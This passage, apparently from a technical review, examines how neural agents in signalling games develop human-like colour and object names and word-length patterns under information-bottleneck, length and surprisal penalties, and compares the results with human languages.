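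The phrase "at every level of complexity" needs some care. Tucker, Shah and colleagues (2025) repeated the open-map experiment in *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity* and found the same ordering. They note that the complexity they plot is the upper bound that training penalises. That bound overstates the information in the messages by different amounts for one-hot and VQ-VIB speakers, so part of the gap between them at equal complexity could come from how complexity is measured. The comparison with the continuous speaker is safer because it concerns only reward.

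With the complexity weight at zero, a higher weight on informativeness led to faster learning and a higher final reward for every kind of speaker on both maps. In these experiments, the speaker gets a gradient from the decoder but none from the listener. The decoder's job in this task is also almost the same as the listener's, since both have to recover a location from the message. A higher weight on informativeness may therefore help by training the speaker more strongly and directly to do what earns the reward.

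### Where human languages lie

Colour naming can be compared with that of people because the World Color Survey records how speakers of 110 languages of non-industrialised societies name the same 330 colour chips. Each chip has a position in CIELAB, a three-dimensional space where distance roughly tracks how different two colours look. Zaslavsky and colleagues used these data to test the bottleneck objective for naming. They calculated the best possible code for each value of the trade-off weight $\beta$. These codes trace a curve that gives the most that words can convey about the exact colour for any number of bits they carry about the chips. The surveyed languages lie just below this curve, and differences in $\beta$ alone account for much of the variation between them.

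As $\beta$ rises along the curve, the best code gains categories through a series of abrupt transitions. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) describes this sequence as roughly matching the order in which languages acquire colour terms, as proposed by Brent Berlin and Paul Kay in 1969. The same paper extends the analysis to names for household objects and animals. Some direct evidence of historical change comes from Nafaanra, a language of Ghana and Côte d'Ivoire, whose colour vocabulary became larger and finer over 40 years while staying close to the curve.

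Human languages occupy only a short stretch of the curve. Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023), in *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, put the surveyed languages between 0.84 and 2.65 bits of complexity. Two to six equally common words with sharp boundaries would carry about as much, whereas a separate word for every chip could take 8.4 bits. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, calculated that this stretch corresponds to $\beta$ between 1, where silence is still the best code, and 1.14. Each extra bit of complexity adds $1/\beta$ bits of understanding, so human vocabularies stop getting finer while another bit would still add nearly 0.9 bits.

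This makes closeness to the curve a weaker test than it sounds. When almost every bit used for words reaches the listener, the only serious waste occurs at category boundaries, where a blurred view of a chip might lead to either of two words. Any system of compact categories has short boundaries, so it should fall close to the curve wherever the categories lie.

Carlsson and colleagues confirmed that efficient systems are common. They placed between 3 and 10 prototypes at random chips, named each chip mostly after nearby prototypes, and kept only systems within the human range of complexity. All of these systems were close to the curve, and on average they were closer than the human languages. Yet 38% of them were clearly unlike any language in the survey. Efficiency therefore doesn't guarantee resemblance to human naming, which has to be measured separately.

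### Measuring resemblance

The usual choice is the normalised information distance. It asks how much the word in one code reveals about the word in another:

$$\mathrm{NID}=1-\frac{I(M_1;M_2)}{\max\big(H(M_1),H(M_2)\big)}$$

The distance between two codes is 0 when they have the same categories, even if they use different words, and 1 when knowing the word in one code doesn't help predict the word in the other. The sorted and scrambled two-word codes for the rods are at a distance of 1, although each carries one bit. The sorted two-word code is at a distance of 0.5 from the four-word code, which subdivides its categories. An intermediate distance can therefore mean that one code is simply finer than the other.

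Colour researchers use a generalised version (gNID) that allows for speakers using different words for the same chip. Carlsson and colleagues set the threshold for "clearly unlike any language" at 0.29.

### Colour names under a rising penalty

In Tucker and colleagues' colour game, the speaker sees one of the 330 chips with some visual noise, and the listener must distinguish it from one randomly drawn distractor. The codebook has 330 entries, enough for one word per chip. As in the navigation task, the researchers raised the complexity weight after the agents had learned to play well.

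As the penalty tightened, the vocabulary shrank because neighbouring colour categories merged. *Towards Human-Agent Communication via the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Tucker, Shah and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the study, describes clusters such as "yellow" and "orange" merging. In the 2025 version, speakers at low complexity used only five words, and their colour map resembled that of Ifugao. At higher complexity they used more words, and their map resembled that of Chiquitano. As the penalty's weight rose, the agents moved along the theoretical curve through the range of human languages. They went from many words to few, the opposite of Nafaanra's change over time, so their path fits the curve better than it fits the history of any particular language.

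The researchers matched each human language to the most similar agent code and averaged the distances between them. The table combines the 2022 and 2025 results. Efficiency loss is the average shortfall from the curve, and lower is better in both columns.

| Speaker | Training | Distance to human systems | Efficiency loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQ-VIB (2022) | all three pressures, penalty rising | 0.16 | 0.03 |
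| One-hot (2022) | all three pressures, penalty rising | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| VQ-VIB (2022) | utility only | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| VQ-VIB (2025) | all three pressures, penalty rising | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| One-hot (2025) | utility only | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| Plain vector quantisation (2025) | utility only | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| Ideal codes on the curve | none | 0.18 | 0 |

In the 2022 comparison, the one-hot speaker matched VQ-VIB on human likeness and came close on efficiency. It has no codebook vectors, so the resemblance to human naming must come mainly from the objective. The one-hot speaker trained on utility alone in 2025 looks very different, and the only change that matters is the removal of the two information terms from its objective. With its codebook, VQ-VIB won more colour games at equal complexity, and its messages had a geometry that one-hot symbols can't have. In the earlier version of the study, the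 distance between two messages predicted the distance between the colours they stood for with an $r^2$ of 0.97, against 0.76 for one-hot speakers. With a larger vocabulary, the codebook vectors formed a colour wheel with black and white in the middle.

The results for one-hot agents trained only for utility also support the point about alien codes. Those agents lost 0.06 in efficiency, about the same as the penalised one-hot speakers, and their naming was still far from human.

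The scoring favours the agents with a rising penalty, though. Annealing produces a series of codes, from fine to coarse, and each human language is matched with the nearest. Agents trained only for utility settle in a narrow range of complexity, so a language with very few colour words, or with many, may have no close match. Part of the gap between 0.16 and 0.42 therefore reflects how much of the range each method covers, and the figures don't separate this from how human-like any single code is. Coverage is still an achievement, since adjusting one weight reproduces the spread of human languages. Without the penalty, Tucker and colleagues could get varied codes only by giving agents codebooks of different sizes.

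### Changing the game instead of the objective

Chaabouni and colleagues' agents had already reached the part of the curve where human languages lie, without any penalty. The speaker had 1,024 words for the 330 chips, and the reward depended only on whether the listener picked the target over a distractor. The researchers varied how different the two colours had to be, to reflect the idea that some societies need to separate close shades and others don't. The distance between the colours had to exceed the 20th percentile of all pairwise distances at the hardest setting, and the 80th at the easiest.

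Across 60 successful games, the codes lay near the curve and carried between 0.84 and 2.8 bits, almost exactly the human range. Codes tended to be more complex when discrimination was finer, but the increase was gradual, and no two settings differed significantly.

The agents also did not go as far as the game would have rewarded. The researchers built artificial codes by clustering the colours and looked for the simplest one with which the agents would never lose.

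| Closest pairs excluded | Simplest perfect code found | Agents' best code | Agents' success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.4 bits | 2.5 bits | 95% |
| 50% | 3.8 bits | 2.7 bits | 99% |
| 80% | 3.1 bits | 2.2 bits | 99% |

The agents gave up the last few per cent of wins and saved between one and three bits. Similarly, successful agents in Kharitonov and colleagues' number game sent little more than the necessary minimum. Chaabouni and colleagues attribute this to the messages being discrete. As they made the messages more continuous, the codes grew more complex and eventually moved away from the curve.

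In *A reinforcement-learning approach to efficient communication*, Kågebäck, Carlsson and colleagues (2020) also changed the environment, by adding noise, and also got near-optimal colour systems from reward alone. Their reward gives partial credit for near misses. If the listener picks a chip at a distance $d$ from the right one, the agents earn $e^{-0.001d^2}$, which is 0.94 at a distance of 8 and 0.08 at a distance of 50. Such a reward partly serves as an informativeness term, because it encourages the agents to group similar colours.

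Changing the environment is thus enough to produce efficient codes of about the right complexity, but it is less successful at producing human categories. Chaabouni and colleagues wrote that their agents' categories "depart to some extent from those typically defined by human color naming". This fits with Carlsson and colleagues' finding that many efficient systems are unlike human ones.

### Naming things in photographs

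The colour experiments used 330 chips in a three-dimensional space. Gualdoni and colleagues applied the same objective to photographs. They used ManyNames, a set of 25,000 images in which about 36 English speakers each gave a one-word name to a marked object, but the agents never saw these names. A baseball player at bat might be called a "man", a "batter" or a "player".

During training, both agents saw two objects from the same photograph, but only the speaker knew which was the target. The researchers chose the other object to be as similar as possible to the target, so a batter might appear with another player from the same field. After training, the speaker saw a single object without its context and produced a word for it, as the human volunteers had done. The researchers then compared the resulting vocabulary with the English one.

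The experiments used 270 pairs of agents, with codebooks of 3,000 entries and many combinations of the three weights. The table gives the three extremes and the mixture that best matched English, averaged over three random seeds. The two gaps are differences from English.

| Weights | Success in the game | Reconstruction error | Complexity gap (bits) | Vocabulary gap (words) | Distance from English |
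|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility only | 95% | 20 | 1.8 | 559 | 0.84 |
| Informativeness only | 83% | 0.13 | 2.8 | 1,687 | 0.60 |
| Complexity only | 58% | 0.32 | 5.2 | 381 | 0.99 |
| Utility 0.005, informativeness 0.98, complexity 0.015 | 72% | 0.23 | 1.5 | 22 | 0.55 |

Agents trained only to keep complexity low ended up with one word that carries no information, so they differ from English by the size of the whole English system, about 5.2 bits and 380 words. Agents trained only to be informative used more than 2,000 words and about 8 bits. Adding a small complexity penalty reduced the vocabulary to about the size of the English one.

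Individual pairs probably missed the size of the English vocabulary by several dozen words, which is more than the reported 22 but still far less than 1,687. The reported figure has a standard error of 35, more than three positive gaps averaging 22 could produce, so it must be the gap between the average vocabulary size and the English one.

Agents trained for utility alone match English poorly, even though they win 95% of their games, because the task rewards a different kind of code. Tucker and colleagues (2025) illustrate the conflict between usefulness and informativeness with a passenger who has two words to help an inattentive driver go straight. The most useful code has one word for "straight enough" and another for everything else. If "straight enough" covers 10 degrees either side and all angles are equally likely, this code carries only 0.31 bits. The most informative two-word code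 splits the circle in half and carries a full bit, but it is useless for this task if the split runs through the straight-ahead position.

The speaker in Gualdoni and colleagues' game can also win with a relative code like "the brighter one", because it sees both objects. Lazaridou and colleagues' early agents seem to have used such a code. Agents trained only for utility had a reconstruction error of 20, against 0.32 for silent ones, which is consistent with a code that tells the listener almost nothing about what the target looks like.

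### Are all three pressures necessary?

Gualdoni and colleagues conclude that a human-like vocabulary needs utility, informativeness and complexity together. The support for this is uneven.

The researchers searched combinations of weights for the one that best matched English, sampling more densely where the results looked interesting, and then reported how well that combination matched English. The best of many candidates will always look good on the measure used to select it. The distance from English barely changed across random seeds, but a different language or set of objects might favour different weights, and the study covers only English. A stronger test would choose the weights using some of the objects and measure the match to English on the rest.

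Mixing cuts the vocabulary from 1,687 words too many to roughly the right number, but it improves alignment only slightly. The distance from human naming falls from 0.60 to 0.55, which is still far from agreement. The agents had learned extra words for unusual objects, and on 1,035 images that are typical of their English names, the distance was 0.45. Gualdoni and colleagues take this to mean that the agents share people's core categories but differ on less typical objects. However, they report this figure only for the best mixture, and typical objects may well be easier for every kind of agent.

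The complexity penalty is the term most likely to be necessary. A weight of about 0.02 on it greatly reduced the vocabulary size and improved the match with English, while the informativeness weight stayed close to 1.

The evidence on utility is limited. The three terms have different units, so their weights are hard to compare, but the table allows a rough estimate of how much each term contributed to the training objective in the best mixture. Going from silence to the lowest reconstruction error adds about 0.19. The 8 bits this takes subtract about 0.08 if the penalty is in nats, and somewhat more because the penalty overestimates the information sent. Raising success in the game from 58% to 95% adds 0.002. If training scores utility as accuracy, as the paper defines it, utility contributed about one hundredth as much as informativeness.

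Utility may also have mattered because every run began with it as the only goal, for 10,000 passes through the data. The researchers then shifted weight to informativeness and finally introduced the complexity penalty. So even agents that ended with a utility weight of zero had first learned a code for winning the game. Training agents on only informativeness and complexity from the start would show whether they need a task at all.

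The colour results leave the same gap because they compare all three pressures with utility alone, which removes informativeness and complexity together. The ideal codes on Zaslavsky and colleagues' curve balance informativeness and complexity without a task. Their distance from human systems is 0.18, compared with 0.15 or 0.16 for the agents. This slightly favours adding utility, but the difference is small relative to the 0.18 figure's standard deviation of 0.10.

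### Help from human labels

The photograph agents never trained on names, but they received each object as 512 numbers from a vision network that had learned to classify images using human labels. Such a network already gives similar numbers to different pictures of dogs, so some of the agents' categories could come from the network.

Gualdoni and colleagues think the effect is negligible because the labels ignore context and are coarser than the names in the test, and because most of the 270 pairs developed vocabularies unlike English despite having the same visual features. The last argument shows that the features aren't sufficient for an English-like vocabulary, but they may still be necessary.

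Human labels play a larger role in the 2025 study by Tucker and colleagues, which also used ManyNames and label-trained vision. During training, the target and the distractor always had different most-common English names, so the agents had a reason to separate exactly the things that English separates. The researchers drew 100 images and, across all pairs, correlated the distances between the agents' messages with the distances between the English words in GloVe, a set of word vectors learned from text. As the weight on informativeness rose, the correlation increased until the messages were about as informative as English names, and then it fell. This is good evidence that too much detail makes a code less like English, and it rests on a different measure from Gualdoni and colleagues' result. It can't show that English categories would emerge unprompted.

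One study, *The Emergence of the Shape Bias Results from Communicative Efficiency* (Portelance, Frank and colleagues, 2021), avoided labels by giving its agents a vision network trained on images alone. The agents talked about computer-generated objects that varied in shape, colour, material and size. Children and adults tend to assume that a new word refers to things of the same shape, and the study tested whether agents would come to favour shape too. The vision network leaned towards local features like colour, so a preference for shape could not have come from it. The researchers varied the agents' need to talk about shape by changing how often the target and distractors differed only in shape. They conclude that a bias towards shape arises from efficient communication, and that it lasts across generations of agents only if the need persists. The objects were far simpler than photographs,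 and there was no penalty on complexity.

### Could learning do the work instead?

People never train against a penalty on mutual information, so the comparison with human languages can explain something only if another pressure has the same effect on people. The main candidate is learning, because words have to pass from one generation to the next and categories that are hard to learn may not survive.

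Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026), in *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals*, review this line of work, including their own 2020 study of colour. In the 2020 study, they generated many artificial ways of dividing colour space into seven categories and measured how convex each was. A category is convex if every colour lying between two of its members also belongs to it, and human colour categories are very nearly convex. They trained neural networks, each learning without communicating, to sort colours into each system's categories. The more convex the system, the better the networks did on colours they hadn't seen. Gyevnar, Dagan and colleagues (2022), in *Communicative Efficiency or Iconic Learning*, also studied single learners, tracking how efficient a colour system is while a learner is still acquiring it. Carlsson and colleagues count both among the proposals that explain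 efficient colour naming without communication.

They also tested how well learnability accounts for human colour naming. They compared the human systems with their random efficient systems and with systems that divide the colour chart by hue alone. All three kinds were highly convex, and a network learned the artificial systems at least as well as the human ones. But the hue-based systems weren't especially efficient, and many of the random systems weren't human-like. Ease of learning and convexity therefore rule out many bad systems but don't single out the human ones.

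Carlsson and colleagues got much closer by repeating the learning over generations. In each generation, a new speaker learns from 300 examples of the previous speaker's colour names, which on average cover at most 60% of the chips. A new listener then learns from the speaker. The two play Kågebäck and colleagues' game, and the speaker's names become the examples for the next generation. The procedure does not penalise complexity.

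| Procedure | Resulting colour systems |
|---|---|
| Learning and communication | Efficient, within the human range of complexity even with 100 words available |
| Learning only | Efficient but often too simple, and about 6% collapse to a single word |
| Communication only | More informative, and often more complex than any surveyed language |

Starting the full procedure from 302 efficient systems that were unlike human ones reduced the average distance to the nearest human language from 0.38 to 0.25. For languages with three colour terms, the procedure matches human naming better than the bottleneck does. The ideal three-term code on the curve looks unlike the systems that people use, whereas most of the simulated three-term systems resembled the human ones and a smaller group resembled the ideal code.

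Agents can therefore develop human-like colour names without a penalty, because learning from limited examples simplifies the code instead. This is compatible with Tucker and colleagues' result, since the penalty may describe the outcome of a process that works through learning in people. But it means that when agents develop human-like names under a penalty, this is only weak evidence that human minds apply a similar one.

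Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik similarly regard most existing models as "how-possibly" explanations, which show that a pressure could produce a feature of language but not whether it did. In their terms, a pressure is sufficient if it separates real languages from unattested ones by itself, and necessary if removing it while keeping the others makes the model get that boundary wrong. Almost every result they review is about sufficiency.

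The pressures are also hard to separate, since efficient systems tend to be simple and simple systems tend to be easy to learn. Imel and Zaslavsky found in 2026 that bottleneck efficiency distinguishes real colour systems from hypothetical variants better than convexity does, and that convexity adds little once efficiency is known. Koshevoy and Szymanik found in 2025 that, under a different definition of cost, convexity predicts how close a system is to optimal better than either complexity or accuracy alone. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik propose removing one pressure at a time, in both people and models, starting with experiments in which people learn an artificial vocabulary, use it with a partner, and then teach it to someone new. For colour, they would also run the same models on a warped colour space to see whether the categories follow its geometry.

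## What changes when a message is a sequence of symbols?

VQ-VIB's penalty applies to a message of one symbol. When a message is a sequence, the speaker also decides how long to make it and how to distribute the meaning across its symbols. In human languages, common words tend to be short, and the order of sounds gives clues to where one word ends and the next begins. Neural agents trained only to win their game show neither pattern, and researchers have tried to produce both by penalising message length or information.

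### Short words for common things

The linguist George Kingsley Zipf observed that the more often people use a word, the shorter it tends to be. He attributed this pattern, now called Zipf's law of abbreviation, to a principle of least effort. *Zipf's Law of Abbreviation in a Logographic Script* (2026) cites evidence for the law from 986 languages and also finds it in Chinese characters, where common characters take fewer strokes.

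An ideal code also gives shorter messages to more common objects. Suppose a speaker must name 1,000 objects with 40 symbols, one of which marks the end of a message. There is one message of length 1 (the end mark alone), 39 of length 2 and 1,521 of length 3. The code with the shortest average message length gives the length-1 message to the most common object, the length-2 messages to the next 39, and length-3 messages to the rest.

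Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019), in *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, gave neural agents this problem as a reconstruction game. The most common object came up in 13% of games and the rarest a thousand times less often, a distribution roughly like that of words in human text. Both agents were recurrent networks, which process a sequence one symbol at a time, and messages could have up to 30 symbols. The table gives average message length, weighted by how often each object came up. Random typing means pressing keys at random until the end mark comes up, and starting again if the resulting message is already in use.

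| Symbols, with end mark | Optimal code | Random typing | Trained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.55 | 7.56 | 26.98 |
| 10 | 2.82 | 11.27 | 26.73 |
| 40 | 2.29 | 21.30 | 29.40 |
| 1,000 | 1.86 | 29.67 | 29.98 |

The agents' messages were nearly as long as the limit allowed, whereas English words average 3.68 letters. With 5, 10 or 40 symbols available, the agents used their longest messages for the most common objects, the reverse of Zipf's law. An earlier survey of human and animal communication had found no system that significantly reversed the law.

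To find the cause, the researchers examined networks before training. Untrained speakers had no preference for long messages and behaved like random typists. Untrained listeners, however, had internal states that were further apart for the trained agents' long messages than for the optimal code or human words. Such listeners can therefore tell long messages apart more easily, and the speaker has no reason to be brief. People behave similarly in laboratory experiments where longer messages take no extra effort.

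### Charging for length

The obvious remedy is to add a charge for each symbol to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}+\alpha\,|m|$$

where $|m|$ is the length of the message. With 40 symbols and $\alpha=0.5$, the average length fell from 29.40 to 7.22 and common objects got shorter messages. This was still about twice the English figure, and fewer training runs succeeded as $\alpha$ rose. With 1,000 symbols, a charge of 1 brought the code close to the optimum, but the agents could not learn to communicate at all under larger charges.

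Rita, Chaabouni and Dupoux (2020) changed both agents in *LazImpa*. Training penalises their "lazy" speaker for message length, and the penalty rises with the pair's accuracy. The penalty per symbol is accuracy to the 45th power divided by 10, which is about 0.001 at 90% accuracy, 0.064 at 99% and 0.1 at 100%. The speaker can therefore try long messages early on and has to shorten them only once they work.

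Their "impatient" listener guesses the object after every symbol, and training averages the loss over all the guesses. Suppose a message about the eight rods has three symbols, only one of which identifies the rod. If that symbol comes last, the listener's loss is 3 bits after each of the first two symbols and 0 after the third, an average of 2 bits. If it comes first, the average is 0. Averaging the loss this way rewards speakers for putting the information early.

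To see which symbols mattered, the researchers replaced each one at random and checked whether the listener's answer changed. Their game had 1,000 objects, an alphabet of 40 symbols and a maximum message length of 30.

| Code | Average length | Average length, weighted by frequency | Symbols that mattered, per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agents | 29.60 | 29.91 | 3.33 |
| Lazy speaker, impatient listener | 5.49 | 3.78 | 2.67 |
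| Average of four human languages | 5.46 | 3.55 | not measured |
| Optimal code | 2.96 | 2.29 | 1.96 |

The ordinary agents' long messages contained a fairly efficient code. Only 11% of their symbols mattered, almost all of them at the very end, and once the other symbols were removed, the code followed Zipf's law. In the new agents' messages, 60% of symbols mattered, and these came at the start.

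Neither change was enough by itself. With a lazy speaker and an ordinary listener, messages stayed near the maximum length. Shortening them removed the informative symbols at the end, so accuracy dropped and the length penalty switched off. Chaabouni and colleagues' penalty was constant, which may be why it worked with an ordinary listener. With an impatient listener and no penalty, common objects got shorter messages, but the average length was still about 20 symbols.

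The averaging in the impatience loss probably contributes to that. If a message leaves the listener with 1 bit of uncertainty after the first symbol and none after the second, the average loss is 0.5. Adding two meaningless symbols at the end reduces it to 0.25. The impatience loss therefore removes padding from the start of a message but slightly favours it at the end, where only the length penalty discourages it.

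### The prior behind the ordinary objective

Both of these papers blame the agents' built-in preferences. Ueda and Taniguchi (2023), in *Lewis's Signaling Game as beta-VAE for Natural Word Lengths and Segments*, offer an additional explanation based on the training objective. They treat the reconstruction game as a variational autoencoder, an autoencoder that pays a charge when its codes, here the messages, depart from a reference distribution called the prior. The agents maximise

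$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log R(x\mid m)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[D\big(S(m\mid x)\,\|\,P(m)\big)\big]$$

where $S(m\mid x)$ is the probability that the speaker sends message $m$ for object $x$, $R(x\mid m)$ is the probability the listener gives to the right object, and $P(m)$ is the prior. The charge has the same form as VQ-VIB's, with a distribution over whole messages in place of the bell curve. In this objective $\beta$ multiplies the charge, whereas in the naming objective it multiplied the cost of misunderstanding.

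The ordinary objective has only the left-hand term, so it seems to have no prior. Suppose, however, that there are $N$ possible messages and the prior gives each a probability of $1/N$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\Big(R(x\mid m)\cdot\tfrac1N\Big)\Big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\log R(x\mid m)\big]-\log N$$

The last term is a constant, so it does not affect the gradient. Ordinary training is therefore the same as maximising the joint probability of object and message in a model where all messages are equally likely. A length penalty corresponds in the same way to the prior $P(m)=e^{-\alpha|m|}/Z$, where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The logarithm of this prior is $-\alpha|m|-\log Z$, and $\log Z$ is again a constant.

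If all messages are equally likely, longer lengths are more likely than shorter ones because more messages have them. With nine symbols including the end mark, there is one message of length 1, 8 of length 2, 64 of length 3, and eight times as many for each further symbol. With a length penalty of $\alpha$ per symbol, each further symbol multiplies a message's prior probability by $e^{-\alpha}$, so each length is $8e^{-\alpha}$ times as likely as the one before it. Shorter lengths become more likely than longer ones only if $\alpha$ exceeds $\ln 8$, about 2.08. The table assumes a limit of 32 symbols.

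| Length charge $\alpha$ | Factor per added symbol | Prior probability of the full 32 symbols | Average length under the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 87.5% | 31.9 |
| 1 | 2.94 | 66% | 31.5 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 8% | 22.6 |
| 2.08 ($\ln 8$) | 1 | 3% | 16.5 |
| 2.20 ($\ln 9$) | 0.89 | 0.3% | 8.2 |
| 3 | 0.40 | almost 0% | 1.7 |

Ueda and Taniguchi conclude that an unnatural prior plausibly contributes to the agents' long messages. But a uniform prior gives every message the same probability, and the proof works because adding it changes no gradient. It can lengthen messages only if something also pushes the speaker to spread its choices over all of them. The full divergence does this, because with a uniform prior it penalises any departure from choosing uniformly at random, and most of the possible messages are long.

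Ordinary training includes a weaker pressure of this kind, the entropy bonus, which averages the speaker's uncertainty over the symbols of a message. A speaker that maximised this bonus would choose symbols at random. With an alphabet of five symbols, its messages would average about five symbols, but those of Chaabouni and colleagues' agents averaged about 27. The listener's preference for long messages still seems necessary to explain the difference.

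The threshold is also a property of the prior, not of the agents. With 40 symbols it is $\ln 39$, about 3.66, but a penalty of 0.5 was enough to shorten the messages to a length of 7.22, and Rita and colleagues' penalty never exceeded 0.1. If the listener understands two messages equally well, any penalty above zero favours the shorter one.

### Charging for surprise

A length charge corresponds to a very crude prior. Above the threshold, and with no limit on length, it is exactly random typing, in which each symbol is equally likely whatever came before. Ueda and Taniguchi replaced it with one that the listener learns, a small language model that predicts each symbol from the earlier ones. The charge then contains the term

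$$-\log P(m)=-\sum_t\log P(m_t\mid m_1,\dots,m_{t-1})$$

which psycholinguists call surprisal. A symbol that the listener fully expects adds nothing. According to surprisal theory, as *Surprise! Uniform Information Density Isn't the Whole Story* (2024) describes it, the surprisal of a word measures the effort that a reader or listener needs to update their expectations. Ueda and Taniguchi's objective therefore balances how much the message conveys against how hard it is to process. It also includes a reward for random choice by the speaker, so the speaker pays nothing extra for synonyms.

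The best possible prior for the listener to learn is the frequency with which the speaker actually sends each message. The average divergence is then $I(X;M)$, so a learned prior turns the charge into a penalty on complexity. An ideal listener would make the left-hand term equal to $I(X;M)-H(X)$, and the whole objective would become

$$(1-\beta)\,I(X;M)-H(X)$$

At $\beta=1$, the value Ueda and Taniguchi aim for, silence and a complete description get the same score. As with VQ-VIB, the agents therefore need a working code before the full penalty applies, so the researchers raise $\beta$ from far below 1 while trying to keep the average reconstruction error below 0.3 nats. At $\beta=1$, codes differ in score only by how far the real listener falls short of an ideal one, both in identifying objects and in predicting messages. The objective therefore favours codes that are easy for this listener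 to learn.

### What each charge limits

A penalty on length and a penalty on information can rank two codes in opposite orders. Suppose the speaker has eight symbols and an end mark to describe the eight rods. In the short code, each rod has its own symbol. In the long code, the speaker sends one symbol ten times for rods 1 to 4 and a different symbol ten times for rods 5 to 8.

| Code | Length with end mark | Information | Length charge at $\alpha=0.5$ | Information charge at $\beta=1$ |
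|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2 | 3 bits | 1.0 | 2.08 nats |
| Long | 11 | 1 bit | 5.5 | 0.69 nats |

The short message carries three times as much information as the long one. The listener's language model learns that the nine repeats always follow, so they have no surprisal. An information penalty therefore does nothing to remove them. A length penalty removes them but still lets the speaker convey as much as its symbols allow. With an alphabet of 1,000 symbols, a message of one symbol and an end mark could convey almost 10 bits. A length penalty limits information only when the alphabet is so small that conveying more meanings requires longer messages.

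Early in training, before the language model has learned which symbols are likely, the information penalty works like a length penalty, because each symbol the speaker chooses deliberately from a nine-symbol alphabet has a surprisal of about $\ln 9$. Ueda and Taniguchi repeated the Zipf experiment with their objective and 32 random seeds, and common objects tended to get shorter messages. Larger alphabets led to longer messages. They attribute this to the starting point, since a speaker that picks at random from 40 symbols, one of which is the end mark, takes 40 picks on average to end a message.

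Human word length also seems to depend on predictability. *Looking forward* (2025) describes how linguists improved on Zipf's account by measuring how predictable a word is in its context instead of how common it is overall, and found that less predictable words tend to be longer.

A listener can predict part of a message only if it has learned the pattern. In *Memory Is Communication*, Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of language-model agents a referential game with eight possible targets, four candidates per round and an alphabet of three symbols. They recorded the shortest message length (one, two or three symbols) at which a pair reached 85% accuracy in the last ten of 40 rounds. This length averaged 2.67 symbols when each target was drawn at random and 1.00 when each target repeated the previous one 95% of the time. Another comparison used a fixed cycle of targets that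 the agents were not told about. The average rose from 2.33 symbols with random targets to 3.00 with a perfectly regular cycle, although a listener that had worked out the cycle would have needed no message. The evidence is preliminary, with three seeds per batch. Pairs in the 95% condition also met only about three different targets in 40 rounds, so they had fewer names to learn.

### Finding words in a stream of symbols

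A long message might consist of words with unmarked boundaries. The linguist Zellig Harris proposed a way to find them. Within a word, the earlier sounds restrict what can come next, and at the end of the word more sounds can follow. *An Efficient, Probabilistically Sound Algorithm for Segmentation and Word Discovery* illustrates his method with the phrase "he's quicker", counting the different sounds that can follow each opening stretch of the phrase and placing boundaries where the count peaks.

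The modern version measures the entropy of the next symbol. Suppose each of an agent's messages is a colour word, *ab* or *cd*, followed by a shape word, *ef* or *gh*, with all four combinations equally common. After *a* the next symbol is always *b*, so its entropy is zero. After *ab* it could be *e* or *g*, so the entropy rises to 1 bit, and the method puts a word boundary there.

This always produces segments if the entropy rises anywhere, even if they mean nothing. Researchers therefore check them indirectly, using objects with a known number of attributes and values. Ueda and Taniguchi took three criteria from earlier work:

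- Messages should contain more boundaries when objects have more attributes.
- The code should contain more distinct segments when each attribute has more values.
- Segments should match the structure of the objects better than single symbols do.

The last criterion uses topographic similarity, which measures whether similar objects get similar messages. For each pair of objects, one distance is the number of attributes that differ, and the other is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one message into the other. Topographic similarity is the rank correlation between these distances. For example, if *ac*, *ad*, *bc* and *bd* mean red circle, red square, blue circle and blue square, topographic similarity is 1. If instead *bd* means red square, *ad* means blue circle and *bc* means blue square, it falls to −0.5, although the code is just as unambiguous. The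 same measure can treat whole segments as the units, which should raise the score if segments act as words, because a word's spelling usually has nothing to do with its meaning.

*On the Word Boundaries of Emergent Languages Based on Harris's Articulation Scheme* had found no meaningful boundaries in codes trained the ordinary way. Ueda and Taniguchi ran the same kind of test with 4,096 objects in five layouts, from two attributes with 64 values each to twelve attributes with two values each. Describing an object fully takes 12 bits in every layout, so only the structure of the meanings differs. Messages had up to 32 symbols from an alphabet of nine, including the end mark. One baseline used the ordinary objective with an entropy bonus. The other kept the autoencoder objective but used a fixed prior equivalent to random typing, which gives a length penalty of $\ln 9$ per symbol. They trained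 each method with 16 random seeds.

Only the learned prior met the two criteria about the numbers of boundaries and segments. No method met the third, because topographic similarity was always higher for single symbols than for segments. The learned prior raised both scores compared with the baselines, but raised the single-symbol score more. The researchers suspect that the agents spell the same word in several ways, which would make segments look more different than they are.

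The paper explains the improvement as a conflict between the two terms of the objective. The listener needs about one surprising symbol per attribute to identify the object, and the penalty discourages surprise everywhere else, so the surprising symbols should cluster at the start of each word. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't fully explain why agents avoid spreading the surprise evenly over the message. The result also depends somewhat on the settings, since the learned prior no longer fully met the criterion about distinct segments when the method required a rise of at least 0.5 bits to place a boundary.

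### Segments that carry meaning

A more direct test uses the meanings to find the segments. Boldt and Mortensen (2025), in *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language*, pair every run of symbols with every combination of meanings, select the pair with the highest mutual information, remove it from the messages and repeat. In one game with pictures of shapes, the method matched 3, 6 with "not gray" and 6, 12, 6, 12 with "green or yellow". Across codes from five games, the average segment length ranged from 1.5 to 3.1 symbols, so treating each symbol as a word would often be wrong.

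In all five codes, there were more alternative segments per meaning than alternative meanings per segment. Ambiguity makes the agents lose games, but synonyms don't. Topographic similarity ranged from 0.04 to 0.39 and showed no clear relation to how many meanings a typical segment combined. In the code that scored 0.04, each segment stood for almost exactly one meaning, so a low score doesn't prove that a code has no meaningful parts.

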